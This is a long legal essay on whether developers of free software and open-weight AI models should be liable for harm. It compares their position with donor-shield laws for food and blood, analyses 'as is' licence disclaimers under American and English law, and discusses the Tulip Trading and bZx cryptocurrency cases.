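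The test is less decisive than it appears. Scarcity is ordinarily a reason to be lenient with suppliers, and legislatures cited it when they protected blood banks from strict liability. How easily people can detect a bad donation seems to matter more. The comparison with blood is convincing here because people who download a program or a model, like patients who receive blood, usually cannot tell by looking whether it is safe.

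If the backdoor had done damage, the outcome of a claim against Collin could have depended on the standard of care. Under a professional standard, he would probably have escaped liability, because open-source projects commonly hand control to a long-standing contributor. Under ordinary negligence, a jury could have asked why he never found out who JiaT75 was. Gross negligence would have been very hard to prove against a tired volunteer whom a group of strangers had deceived.

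### Hosts and researchers

Lawsuits against individual contributors would often be pointless, because many have no money and some are anonymous. Choi therefore expects more from "code banks", the platforms that receive and distribute donated code much as food banks handle donated food. The largest is GitHub, which Microsoft bought in 2018. He would give each platform its own duties, such as verifying contributors' identities, scanning for known flaws and warning users when a project looks abandoned, rather than make it automatically liable for every mistake its users make. An important project might need more than one maintainer. Similar duties could apply to sites that host AI models.

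Identity checks would meet resistance, since open-source programmers have a long tradition of anonymity, which has some constitutional protection in the United States. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities disclose their major donors to the state. Code contributors could argue that they are donors too. Choi replies that California had hardly used the donor lists to investigate fraud, whereas there is good evidence that identifying contributors would deter sabotage. Courts have similarly split over whether to reveal who donated infected blood, with some refusing for fear of deterring other donors.

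The research exemption would cover code that scholars publish so that others can check their results. To qualify, scholars might have to use a platform reserved for academic work, which could restrict riskier code to credentialed researchers. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, proposes a similar combination for generative AI, with the same standards for open and proprietary models and a narrow safe harbour for non-commercial research.

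Research material is hard to confine to research. Choi mentions TinyImages, an academic image collection from MIT that became a standard resource for training image-recognition systems, until its creators found disturbing flaws and withdrew it. He accepts that academic work may lose its exemption once it is widely used. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but somebody leaked them within about a week. A safe harbour for research models would have to specify whether a developer keeps its protection after a leak, and how hard it must try to prevent one.

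### From code to models

*Tainted Source Code* is about conventional software, but Choi says its reasoning extends to open-weight models, a subject he takes up in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*. Choi thinks people have tacitly assumed that the label "open source" brings immunity, so critics of open models have focused on disputing whether those models deserve the label. He regards that dispute as beside the point. Donating a model may be generous and highly beneficial, but the usual reasons for requiring care still apply.

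This is hard to reconcile with one of the options in the earlier article. Under that option, donors of code would be liable only for gross negligence while sellers would have to take ordinary care, so liability would depend on whether the code was a gift. The two works are more consistent under the professional standard, which Choi would also apply to commercial developers. A company that published its weights and a company that sold access would then both have to do what competent model builders do.

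A professional standard presupposes some agreement about what competent developers do. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) acknowledges that scholars who want AI developers to owe special duties to the public agree little on what those duties should be. Without settled custom, a professional standard could excuse almost any conduct that some experts are willing to defend.

In the painkiller example, suppose the person with liver damage had downloaded the model, and a statute like the Emerson Act protected its developer. The person's claim would probably fail unless the developer knew the model was likely to give dangerous doses. Under a statute like the blood shield laws, the person could recover by proving ordinary or professional negligence, for instance by showing that the developer skipped a test that other developers routinely ran.

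### Volunteers, public benefit and free speech

Choi considers three common objections to liability for open source, including that volunteers deserve leniency because they could have given nothing. He replies that American law generally expects care from generous people too, citing the history of charitable immunity and of the donation statutes.

This rules out complete immunity but not a more lenient standard. Congress and most state legislatures have made some donors and volunteers liable only for serious faults, so an open-source programmer can reasonably ask for the same treatment. The objection does little to help a company that publishes a model as part of its business, unless the company can show that it resembles a food donor.

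Another objection is that open source is too valuable to burden with liability. Choi cites a 2024 estimate that widely used open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion to its users, and that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software without it. If maintainers withdrew for fear of lawsuits, the systems that depend on them could fail. Choi replies that food and blood are at least as valuable, and legislatures still refused to excuse every kind of carelessness. He also doubts that more free code is always better, since so much of it is unmaintained.

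People make the same objection about AI models. Stanford HAI's *Considerations Governing Open Foundation Models*, a 2023 policy brief, warned that liability for downstream harm would probably hurt open developers disproportionately. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* criticises proposed reforms that it says would discourage open development of the most advanced models. R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* recommends liability shields that vary with the level of risk.

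The food and blood laws show that legislators thought some liability was compatible with a steady supply, but not how many AI developers would stop publishing if they faced liability. A food donor can limit the risk by checking a date or a temperature, while the developer of a general-purpose model has no comparably simple check. That is a good reason to tell developers clearly what they must do, but a weaker reason to exempt them, because a developer exempt from liability has less reason to find out whether its model is dangerous.

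The last objection is that code is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects from government restriction. It rests largely on three cases. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program, but US export rules required a licence. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that his source code was expression and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online. The Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and sent the case back to the trial court to reconsider the export rules.

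In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. Choi concludes that the protection for software is thin. He quotes the legal scholar Kyle Langvardt's finding that, in every case except *Bernstein*, courts treated the effect on expression as incidental and the government won.

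None of the three cases was a claim for compensation by someone injured by a program, so they support Choi's conclusion only indirectly. Bernstein and Junger objected to needing permission to publish. Negligence law lets developers publish without permission but makes them pay damages if their carelessness hurts someone. The prospect of enormous damages can also deter people from speaking, which is why the Supreme Court limited libel claims by public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964).

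The reasoning in *Junger* gives model weights a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. Weights are billions of numbers produced by training, and although researchers study them, programmers do not read them to learn one another's ideas. Whether a chatbot's answers are speech is a separate question. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication of open models. It also favours enforcement after the fact against concrete harms from misuse, whether the model is open or closed. A negligence rule for developers is compatible with much of that position, though the institute may have meant enforcement against the people who misuse models.

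### When the gift hurts a stranger

Spoiled food usually hurts the person who eats it. That helps to justify a lower standard for donors, because the people who bear the extra risk also get the free meal. Many would accept a slightly greater chance of illness rather than go hungry. The Emerson Act's exception for gross negligence applies to injury to the "ultimate user or recipient" of the food.

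A free model can hurt people who never used it. A criminal might use one to write software that shuts down a hospital, or a pharmacy might install one that gives its customers the wrong doses. The people harmed were not given the model and may not know it exists. If the developer owed them less care because it charged nothing, they would bear the losses from a gift made to someone else.

The comparison already fits ordinary open-source code poorly in this way, because attackers who exploit a flaw in a free component often steal data belonging to customers of the company that installed it. Blood is again a closer match than food, since a patient infected by a transfusion can pass HIV to a partner, and the shield laws kept liability for negligence.

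A legislature could respond by lowering the standard only towards people who choose to use the free model, and requiring ordinary care towards everyone else. German law already draws this line for gifts. The result would resemble the American compromise on charities that Rutledge condemned, but it would be less harsh because users could still sue over gross negligence. The line would be hard to draw for AI, however. The pharmacy chose the free model, but the people who relied on its answers were customers who had not chosen it.

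Food donors also tend to have fewer alternatives than AI developers. A supermarket must often either give food away or throw it out, so a law that discourages donation wastes food. A developer with a finished model can sell access to it or host it for free, and can still correct it afterward. If liability discouraged an open-weight release, people might still be able to use the model, but they would lose the freedom to run it themselves and alter it.

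## "As is" clauses: what a free licence can and cannot disclaim

Unlike food donors, who are protected by legislation, developers who give away software usually write their own protection, in a licence that supplies the program "as is" and denies liability for any harm it causes. How much of that denial a court will enforce depends on who is suing, where, and what they lost. The best-known American decision on the limits of such terms concerned a charitable hospital.

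### A release signed in the admission room

On June 11, 1956, Hugo Tunkl entered the UCLA Medical Center, a non-profit research hospital, and signed its conditions of admission. He was in great pain, under sedation and probably unable to read them. One condition released the hospital from liability for its employees' negligence, as long as it had chosen them carefully. Tunkl later sued over his treatment by two of its doctors, and his widow continued the case after he died. A jury found that he knew or should have known what he was signing, so the trial court ruled for the hospital.

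The California Supreme Court, in *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963), reversed unanimously. California's Civil Code forbids contracts that excuse a person's own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. Judges had disagreed about how far this covered negligence, but they agreed that no release could stand if it affected the public interest. Justice Tobriner described six features of such a release and said that a transaction need only have some of them. The hospital's had all six. A free AI model has some:

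1. The business is of a type generally thought suitable for public regulation. Governments already regulate AI, so a model probably qualifies, especially one offered for medical use.
2. The service is of great public importance, and some people need it. A hospital patient cannot do without treatment. Most people could do without a particular model, though perhaps not someone who asks a chatbot because they cannot afford a doctor.
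3. The supplier will serve any member of the public, or anyone who meets its standards. A licence granted to "any person obtaining a copy" fits better than a research hospital that selects its patients.
4. Because the service is essential, the supplier has a decisive advantage in bargaining. Nobody negotiates the licence of a free model, but a user who can choose among many free models is not at the developer's mercy.
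5. The supplier imposes a standard contract and does not offer protection against negligence for a reasonable extra fee. Free licences are standard contracts. A developer that also sold a version with a guarantee could argue that users had a choice.
6. The customer's person or property comes under the supplier's control. This fits open weights badly, because users run the model on their own computers and can alter it. It fits a free chatbot better, since the developer can change the model overnight.

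A free medical chatbot is therefore the case most similar to the hospital's. But a California court might well enforce a release for general-purpose weights that a programmer downloaded to experiment with.

The hospital also argued that at least charity patients should be able to sign away their claims. The court saw no difference between the care owed to paying and non-paying patients, and quoted Rutledge's opinion in *Georgetown*. It also rejected the argument that a research hospital needed an exemption because some of its treatments had no settled standards. Patients would still have to prove negligence, and the standard of care would reflect the experimental nature of the treatment. An AI developer could make the same argument about a new technology, and a court could give the same answer.

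A later Californian case limits releases further. The law firm Horvitz & Levy describes a cyclist who signed a release before a ride, then hit a pothole in Oakland and suffered a brain injury. The state's Supreme Court held that the release could not shield the city from a claim that it had breached a statutory duty meant to protect public safety. The *Tunkl* test applies only to common-law negligence. If California imposed safety duties on AI developers by statute and let injured people sue over them, a licence probably could not block those claims.

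### Whether a free download makes a contract

Tunkl had a document in front of him, but the plaintiffs in the Second Circuit's *Specht v. Netscape Communications Corp* (2002) had downloaded a free program called SmartDownload without seeing any licence. Netscape's web page mentioned the licence only below the download button, where users had to scroll to find it. The plaintiffs alleged that Netscape secretly used the program to track which files they downloaded. Netscape replied that the licence required them to arbitrate.

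Applying California law, the court held that users who clicked the download button did not accept terms that a reasonably prudent user would not have known about. The lack of a price counted against Netscape, because the court thought that people urged to download something free at once were not in the position of parties bargaining over a paper contract. The result would have been different for Netscape's browser, which nobody could install without clicking "Yes" to its licence.

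Open models raise the same problem. The *Kimi-K3* page, where the Chinese developer Moonshot AI offers the model for download, gives short commands that fetch and run it. A user can copy one without opening the licence. An experienced programmer would expect a licence and might struggle to deny knowing about it, but a beginner following a tutorial would have a better case for saying they didn't know.

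An American contract also requires consideration, meaning something given in exchange. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), Robert Jacobsen managed a free software project for model railways, and a company that sold a competing program allegedly copied some of the project's files without giving the credit that the licence required. The Federal Circuit rejected the company's argument that Jacobsen had no economic rights to protect because he charged nothing. It reasoned that giving software away can win market share, build a reputation and attract improvements from strangers, so the lack of payment does not imply a lack of economic consideration.

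*Jacobsen* was a copyright case about the conditions for copying, and it does not establish that a user has agreed to give up a claim for injury. *Contract Law in Context* (Hillman, 2010) offers a more general test, under which a condition usually counts as consideration if it goes beyond what is needed to hand over a gift. The Kimi K3 licence probably passes, because it requires some large businesses to display the model's name and others to negotiate a separate agreement. The MIT licence, a short and very common open-source licence, is a closer case because it asks users only to keep its notices on copies. This reasoning has a drawback for a company that relies on it, because the benefits that make its licence a contract also make the company look less like a donor.

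In *Software Liabilities and Free Software*, the security expert Schneier (2008) reassured programmers of free software that new liability rules would not reach them, because "with free software—or free anything—there's no contract." In his view, the programmer and the user are not seller and buyer. He expected companies that sold support for free programs to provide protection against liability and pass on the cost of insurance.

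Readers objected within hours. A law student pointed out that tort law exists to cover people who have no contract with each other, and another reader gave the example of a driver who bumps a stranger's car. Schneier was discussing contractual liability, and he makes a good point about warranties, but the lack of a contract does not protect anyone from a negligence claim. It also undermines the licence, because a user who has made no contract has not agreed to give up the right to sue. The developer could then use the "as is" clause only as a warning, for example to argue that the user should not have relied on the model.

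### The words of the licences

The odd wording and capital letters in these clauses come largely from the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that nearly every US state has enacted. Its Article 2, which governs sales of goods, adds certain promises, called implied warranties, to a sale unless the seller excludes them. Under § 2-316, a written exclusion of the warranty of merchantability, the promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purposes, must use the word "merchantability" and be conspicuous. Expressions such as "as is" normally exclude all the implied warranties by themselves.

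Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which came with an earlier Kimi model, keeps the MIT licence's disclaimer. The software comes "as is", so users take it with its faults, and "without warranty of any kind, express or implied", which covers both promises the supplier made and promises the law adds. The disclaimed warranties include merchantability, fitness for a particular purpose (suitability for a special need known to the seller) and non-infringement (a promise that the software does not violate anybody else's rights).

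An express promise is harder to cancel than an implied one. Under § 2-316, the promise generally prevails if it and the disclaimer cannot reasonably stand together. A developer that sold access to a model advertised as safe for dosage advice could not safely rely on "as is" in the small print. A free model, though, may carry no warranty to exclude, because the UCC defines a sale as a transfer of title for a price. In *Specht*, the Second Circuit also doubted that Article 2 applied to downloaded software, though it did not need to decide. A programmer writing on the Hansen Partnership blog says the "as is" clause began as notice that people who receive free code must fix it themselves if it breaks.

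The MIT licence's other sentence disclaims the authors' liability for "any claim", whether the injured person sues for breach of contract or in tort. Negligence is a tort, but the licence does not mention it by name, and some American courts require a clearer disclaimer. In *Gross v. Sweet* (1979), New York's highest court refused to enforce a release that a parachuting student had signed, because it did not plainly cover the school's own negligence.

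NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement (2026) avoids that gap by denying liability in tort "including negligence". Users must decide for themselves whether the model is suitable, and they "assume any risks". The agreement also expressly denies liability for harm from the model's output, and Moonshot's newer licence for Kimi K3 likewise provides the output "as is". Older software licences had no reason to mention output separately, but a model's output can itself cause harm, for example by giving the wrong dose of a painkiller.

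NVIDIA's terms are narrower than the MIT licence's in other ways. NVIDIA denies liability only "to You", the person who accepts the licence, and makes an exception where the law requires one, giving deliberate and grossly negligent acts as examples. NVIDIA gives up little by making this exception because, according to *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024), many common-law jurisdictions, including several US states, will not enforce disclaimers of gross negligence or fraud. The article calls the disclaimers in open-source licences "wishful thinking".

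### A business that loses money

Suppose a wholesaler uses a free model to set its prices and loses $200,000 because the model miscalculates. In the United States, the wholesaler will almost certainly recover nothing. If Article 2 applies, § 2-719(3) allows the supplier to exclude consequential damages (losses that follow from a defect, such as lost profits) unless the exclusion is unconscionable, and it does not presume that excluding commercial losses is unconscionable. A negligence claim would face the economic loss rule, which generally bars recovery for purely financial losses. Choi reports that since the mid-1990s American courts have left software failures mainly to contract law, especially when nobody was physically injured.

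English law protects the wholesaler a little more. Under section 2(2) of the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can exclude liability for negligently caused financial loss or property damage only if the exclusion is reasonable. The Act covers notices as well as contract terms, so the developer gains nothing by arguing that its licence is not a contract. The price could matter here, because a court may well think it reasonable for a supplier that was paid nothing to exclude liability for another company's lost profits. The Act exempts contracts so far as they transfer intellectual property, but an English court has read that exemption narrowly in a software dispute.

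The wholesaler must also prove that the developer owed it a duty of care for purely financial loss. The disclaimer helps the developer here too, much as the words "without responsibility" protected the bank from liability in *Hedley Byrne*. But the House of Lords held in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a case about a careless house survey, that such a disclaimer must also be reasonable.

### A user who is injured

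The person with liver damage downloaded the model and accepted its licence. Section 2-719(3) treats an exclusion of consequential damages as prima facie unconscionable when consumer goods injure someone. That presumption is strong, but it is part of sales law and does not directly govern a negligence claim about a gift. To decide whether the licence bars that claim, an American judge would turn to the state's own rules on releases. Many states enforce a clear release of ordinary negligence for optional activities such as gym training. In California, the patient could argue that medical advice is more like hospital care than gym training, and in New York, that the MIT licence does not mention negligence.

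In England the patient has a much simpler answer, because section 2(1) of the 1977 Act bars a business from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence, however clearly the disclaimer is worded. Section 65 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 now sets the same rule for consumers, and neither Act makes an exception for things given away. Users do not accept a risk merely by agreeing to a clause about it, so NVIDIA's wording about assuming risks would add little. The ban applies only to those acting in the course of business, so an unpaid hobbyist might still be able to rely on a disclaimer. The new EU product liability law also forbids suppliers from contracting out of the liability it imposes.

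Few patients will download a leading model themselves. The Kimi K3 weights, for example, are 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), too large for an ordinary home computer to run. Most people will use such a model through another company's app. That company has accepted the developer's licence, but its customers usually have not. They may have agreed to the app's terms, but those protect the developer only if written to cover it. An injured customer may therefore be in the same position as a bystander when suing the developer.

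### A bystander who never saw the licence

If the user instead gives the wrong dose to an elderly parent, the parent has not agreed to the licence. Christopher Specht, the named plaintiff in *Specht*, was in a similar position. He never used SmartDownload, but he ran a website from which other people downloaded files, and he alleged that Netscape had intercepted information about those downloads. Netscape argued that its licence bound him because he benefited from the program. The Second Circuit found the supposed benefit too speculative to bind him.

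The MIT licence disclaims liability for "any claim", which is wide enough to include the parent's, but two people cannot ordinarily contract away a third person's rights. The disclaimer would therefore not be a defence, though the parent would still have to prove negligence. Bitcoin developers have raised the MIT licence in English litigation, but that litigation concerned lost property rather than an injury to a stranger.

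NVIDIA deals with bystanders differently. Anyone who accepts its licence must indemnify, or reimburse, it for third-party claims related to their use or distribution of the model or its output. The parent could still sue NVIDIA, which could then try to recover the money from the son or daughter who asked the question. The Hansen Partnership blog defends indemnities as a way to move liability to those who make money from free code. Read literally, NVIDIA's clause also covers people who make no money from the model, so a student would have to reimburse one of the world's richest companies.

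A court might not read the indemnity as making users pay for NVIDIA's own negligence. The licence chooses Delaware law, and courts there, as in many states, require very clear language before they make one party pay for another's negligence. This indemnity does not mention negligence, although the clause just before it does. Its value is also limited to what the user can pay, so it would be useful to NVIDIA against a large company that built the model into a product but nearly worthless against most individuals.

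### Defects the developer knows about

A developer may find a dangerous fault in a model before release and publish it anyway, without mentioning the fault. The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, approved in 2009, addresses this situation for software. Under § 3.05(b), a supplier promises that its software has no material hidden defects that it knew about at the time of transfer, and it cannot disclaim this promise. Hillman, who led the drafting, explains that an "as is" clause should protect suppliers from liability for faults they did not know about, but not for what amounts to fraud.

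The *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, as described in Communications of the ACM, include a promise by suppliers about material hidden defects. A defect is material if it is serious enough to justify ending the contract, and hidden if the testing that the user did, or should have done, would not reveal it. Suppliers can avoid liability by disclosing the defect in terms that a reasonable user would understand. But the promise applies only to a supplier who receives "money or a monetary obligation". Elsewhere the *Principles* accept that open-source users can give consideration without paying, so a free licence can be a contract under them and still lack this protection.

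Cem Kaner, a lawyer and software-testing expert, told CIO in *New software contract principles prompt worries* that the final version went "to great lengths to exclude open-source software". When a paid product contains free components, Kaner said, judges would have to decide case by case how far the promise covers them. Commercial suppliers disliked the rule for other reasons. A lawyer named Radcliffe objected, CBS News reported, that suppliers usually disclaim all warranties, as the UCC permits, and that nobody could be sure which bugs in a rough first release were "material" or "hidden".

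The *Principles* are not law unless a court adopts them. If one did, and the developer's own tests had shown the model doubling doses, the subscriber in the painkiller example would have a contract claim that no licence could remove, but someone who downloaded the same model for free would not. This is one of the few rules that depend on price, and its stated basis fits that distinction poorly. Hillman derives the rule from good faith, the duty to disclose and the law of fraudulent concealment, yet hiding a danger is no more honest when the product is free. The downloader could still sue in tort, either for fraud or under the Restatement's rule about gifts that the giver knows to be dangerous.

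### Bans on harmful uses

Many model licences also prohibit certain uses, which traditional open-source licences do not. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Among those with a licence, 12.1% had one that restricted how the model could be used, while 61.5% had a standard open-source licence. The researchers also ran a free tool that let people choose restrictions for their own licences, and studied 308 of the results. Users most often chose bans on deception, lawbreaking and malware, and least often chose bans on activities that risk death or bodily harm, perhaps because they found it hard to imagine a text generator causing such harm.

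Developers present licence bans on certain uses as safety measures. When a US government agency asked in 2024 about the risks of open models, Meta replied that its policy for Llama 2 prohibited specific high-risk uses. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, advise policymakers not to take such terms at face value. By then, developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sued for damages or an order to stop a prohibited use. They might have lost, because copyright may not protect weights, which leaves it unclear what the developer is licensing, and a contract binds only people who deal with the developer. McDuff and colleagues add that the tools for detecting violations are severely lacking.

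In a negligence case, a licence's ban on certain uses is weak evidence of care, because it takes little effort to write and prevents little harm, since criminals ignore licences. A ban is more valuable when it changes what honest users do, such as when a hospital's lawyers reject a model because its developer has not approved it for diagnosis. It is also easier to enforce on a hosted service, where the developer can close accounts.

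A claimant may use the same ban to argue that the developer foresaw the harm. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that American courts already admit companies' internal safety reports and risk analyses as proof of what they knew or could foresee. A published list of forbidden uses is easier to obtain than an internal report. If a licence forbids unlicensed medical advice, the developer can hardly deny having considered that users might ask medical questions.

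Developers might respond by deleting their lists of forbidden uses, and it would be perverse if the law rewarded them for it. American evidence law deals with a similar worry about repairs. Courts generally do not admit a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, so that owners are not afraid to make one. That rule would not cover a ban published with the model, before any accident. But deleting the ban would gain the developer little, because foreseeability is an objective test. The Kimi K3 licence has no list of forbidden uses and only tells users to obey the law, yet a court could still ask what a reasonable developer in Moonshot's position would have expected people to do with the model.

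A licence's bans on certain uses are least relevant when the harm comes from the model's own errors. Someone who asks for a safe dose is not misusing the model, and no sensible licence would forbid the question. If the answer caused harm, a court would be more interested in whether the developer had tested the model's answers.

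## Free code in court: Bitcoin, bZx and Uniswap

The developers of bitcoin's main network publish its software under the MIT licence and have no contract with the people who use it. In 2021 a company asked the English courts to make them and others recover coins it said it had lost. The case never reached trial, but it produced two detailed judgments on what the developers of free software may owe to people who rely on it. American courts have since dealt with similar claims about software for trading cryptocurrency. These disputes were about money, not injury, and none involved AI. But the judges had to decide when developers must protect people who use code they have already released, and the same question arises for AI models.

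### The missing bitcoin

Bitcoin is a digital currency that exists only as entries in a public ledger. Each holding has an address, and its owner can move the coins only with a private key, which is a secret string of letters and numbers. If the owner loses the key, no bank can replace it.

Tulip Trading, a company registered in the Seychelles, claimed to own bitcoin at two addresses, worth about $4 billion in April 2021. Its chief executive, Craig Wright, also claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of bitcoin. Wright said that hackers had broken into the computers at his home in Surrey in February 2020 and taken the encrypted files that contained the keys. The developers doubted that there had been a hack, and asked why the coins had never moved and why Wright had responded by wiping his own hard drives.

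Tulip did not know who the hackers were, so it sued sixteen defendants it said controlled the software of four bitcoin networks. Fifteen were individuals and one was a Swiss association. Tulip wanted them to write a patch, a small change to the software, that would move the coins to a new address or give Tulip new keys to the old addresses. It offered to pay for the work.

Anyone can propose a change to this software, which is stored on GitHub, but only people with the right password can add it to the official version. Tulip argued that this gave the developers control. The developers replied that they were part of a large, shifting group with no organisation. They also said that the people whose computers run the networks would reject a patch that went against the whole idea of bitcoin, and that a network might split in two as a result.

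None of the defendants was in England, so Tulip first had to show a "serious issue to be tried", meaning a real chance of winning. It argued that the developers owed it a duty of care and a fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty that a trustee owes to the people whose property the trustee looks after.

### Falk's judgment: no duty to rescue

In *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association & Ors* (High Court, 2022), Mrs Justice Falk found that Tulip had no realistic case, even assuming it could prove the facts it alleged.

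Because Tulip's loss was purely economic, the developers could owe it a duty of care only if they had a special relationship with it, such as one created by an assumption of responsibility. Tulip argued that they had assumed responsibility by taking control of the networks. But Falk saw that Tulip was complaining about a failure to act, for which English law seldom imposes liability. She quoted Lord Reed's distinction, from an earlier Supreme Court case, between "making things worse" and "not making things better". A passer-by who sees a stranger's house on fire need not call the fire brigade, but a person who carelessly started the fire may have to pay for the damage.

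The law is equally reluctant to hold one person liable for another's wrongdoing, even when the wrongdoing was easy to foresee. But a defendant may be liable if it had control over the wrongdoer, as prison officers did when young offenders in their charge escaped and damaged a yacht. It may also be liable if it took on protecting the victim or created the danger. The bitcoin developers had no control over the hackers, and Tulip did not allege that they had made a hack more likely. The software was working as designed, letting people move coins only with the key.

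Falk also doubted that the law could impose a continuing duty on "a fluctuating body of individuals". The developers had never promised to keep working on the software, and some might have worked on it only occasionally. The duty would also have no clear limit, since developers would have to investigate everyone who claimed to have lost a key, on a system that keeps owners anonymous. If they gave the coins to the wrong person, the real owner might sue them in another country, and Falk thought it far from obvious that they could get insurance. Owners could protect themselves more easily, for example by keeping copies of their keys in different places.

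The fiduciary claim failed for similar reasons. A fiduciary must be loyal to the people it serves, and Tulip accepted that the developers would have to serve all bitcoin owners. The patch Tulip wanted would benefit only Tulip and might harm anyone else with a claim to the coins. Other owners might also object to a change that let coins move without a key.

Falk left open a duty in other circumstances. At paragraph 74, she accepted that developers might owe some kind of duty if, for their own advantage, they introduced a bug or feature that made owners less secure. She later added that developers might have to take reasonable care not to harm users when they changed the software. If they did control the networks, they might even have to fix bugs that threatened the networks' operation. None of this helped Tulip, because its complaint was not about an update or a bug. These remarks are more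 relevant to AI than the decision itself, because a model that tells a user to take double the correct dose of a painkiller is more like a faulty update than a stolen key.

The main network's developers also relied on the disclaimer in the MIT licence. Falk accepted that it was relevant to whether they had assumed responsibility, as the bank's disclaimer had been in *Hedley Byrne*. But she was not sure users would take it to mean that the people who controlled a network accepted no responsibility for any aspect of its operation, so she would not have dismissed the claim because of the disclaimer alone. A similar disclaimer might be more effective for a developer that only publishes weights, because such a developer does not operate anything afterward.

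Falk's reasons did not depend on the software being free. Tulip alleged that the developers were paid for their work, and Falk thought Tulip's own offer to pay them weakened its case, because the offer was inconsistent with its claim that they were already in breach of a duty. She came closest to treating price as relevant when discussing banks, which can owe their customers a duty not to make suspicious payments. Tulip wanted a similar duty for bitcoin, but Falk replied that a bank's duty starts from its contract with the customer. But a free service can also have a contract with its users.

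### The appeal: control as a source of duty

The Court of Appeal reversed this decision in *Tulip v Van der Laan and ors* (2023). Lord Justice Birss, with the other two judges agreeing, held that Tulip's case was arguable and should go to trial.

Birss thought Falk had inadvertently treated a disputed claim as fact. The parties disagreed about whether the developers were a shifting crowd or a small group with the passwords, and the court could not settle that without a trial. He cited the legal scholar Angela Walch, who calls the decentralised governance of such networks a myth, although other academics disagree with her.

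Birss based much of his reasoning on the developers' alleged control. A bank's programmers answer to its board, and regulators supervise the bank, but on Tulip's account nobody supervised bitcoin's developers, who made decisions for everyone who owned the currency. Birss therefore thought it arguable that they must not use this power to benefit themselves at the owners' expense. Falk had raised the same possibility at paragraph 74, but unlike her, Birss thought this would be a fiduciary duty.

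Birss then considered whether the developers might also have to fix bugs that people reported. An owner who wrote a fix for a bug could not add it to the official software unless the developers agreed. Because the developers could prevent anyone else from making the repair, he thought it arguable that they had to make it themselves. Owners had no choice but to place "their property into the care of the developers".

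A duty to recover Tulip's coins would go further still. But Birss pointed out that it would involve updating code, which the developers already did. Tulip had also proposed to change its case so that the duty would arise only after a court had decided who owned the coins, and the developers would not have to investigate ownership themselves. Some owners might object to the patch, but trustees often have to make decisions that favour one beneficiary over another.

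This argument depends on the developers' exclusive control. Plenty of programmers could have written Tulip's patch, but only the developers could add it to the official software. The developer of a free hosted chatbot also has exclusive control, because users cannot correct the chatbot themselves, whereas anyone with the necessary skill and equipment can retrain their own copy of downloaded weights.

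The Court of Appeal added little to the law of negligence. Tulip had argued that the developers owed a duty of care because they were fiduciaries, so Birss let the duty of care claim go to trial with the fiduciary one without examining it separately. He did not say whether Falk was right about economic loss and failures to act in negligence, and he did not discuss the MIT licence. He acknowledged that Tulip could win only if the law on fiduciary duties developed significantly.

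In March 2024, another High Court judge ruled in a separate case that Wright was not Satoshi Nakamoto, and later found that he had forged documents to support his claim. Tulip dropped its case against the developers that year. *When Code Creates Duty* (Mondoh, 2025) points out that the appeal did not establish that developers owe such duties. No court decided whether the defendants controlled the networks or whether Tulip had owned the coins.

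### bZx: a promise of safety and a stolen key

bZx was software for lending cryptocurrency and trading with borrowed funds. Its website called it "non-custodial", meaning that users kept control of their own passwords and money. According to a group of users who later sued, its creators also told people that they need never worry about hackers. But its developers had private keys that gave access to all the funds on two of the three blockchains (shared digital ledgers) that it used.

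In November 2021 a hacker emailed one of bZx's developers a Word document containing hidden malicious software, which let the hacker into the developer's digital wallet. The hacker found a private key there and used it to steal about $55 million. Funds on the third blockchain were safe because the project had finished improving its security there. Hackers had already attacked bZx three times in 2020 and taken about $9 million.

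In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), nineteen users who had lost a total of $1.7 million sued for negligence in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California. When the defendants asked Judge Burns to dismiss the case, he had to assume that the users' allegations were true, and he let the negligence claim continue.

California, like England, generally requires a special relationship before a person can recover for purely economic loss. Its courts consider six factors:

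1. how far the transaction was intended to affect the plaintiff;
2. how foreseeable the harm was;
3. how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered harm;
4. how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to the harm;
5. how morally blameworthy the conduct was;
6. whether imposing a duty would help to prevent future harm.

Burns thought these factors supported a duty. The plaintiffs were the people the software was meant for, and the earlier attacks made another one foreseeable. The alleged promises of safety made the defendants' conduct more blameworthy. The defendants argued that users had custody of their own funds, but Burns found that meaningless when a hacker who tricked one developer could take everything. He also held that the terms of use did not bind the users, because the link to them was in small print at the bottom of a web page, below at least eighteen other links.

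Falk had rejected Tulip's claim, which also involved theft by a stranger and complaints about missing precautions. This claim survived because the bZx developers had allegedly created the danger themselves by keeping keys to other people's money and failing to secure them. In Lord Reed's terms, they had made things worse. There was also a promise about the risk that led to the loss, whereas Falk found that the bitcoin developers had given no assurance that they would keep making changes for owners.

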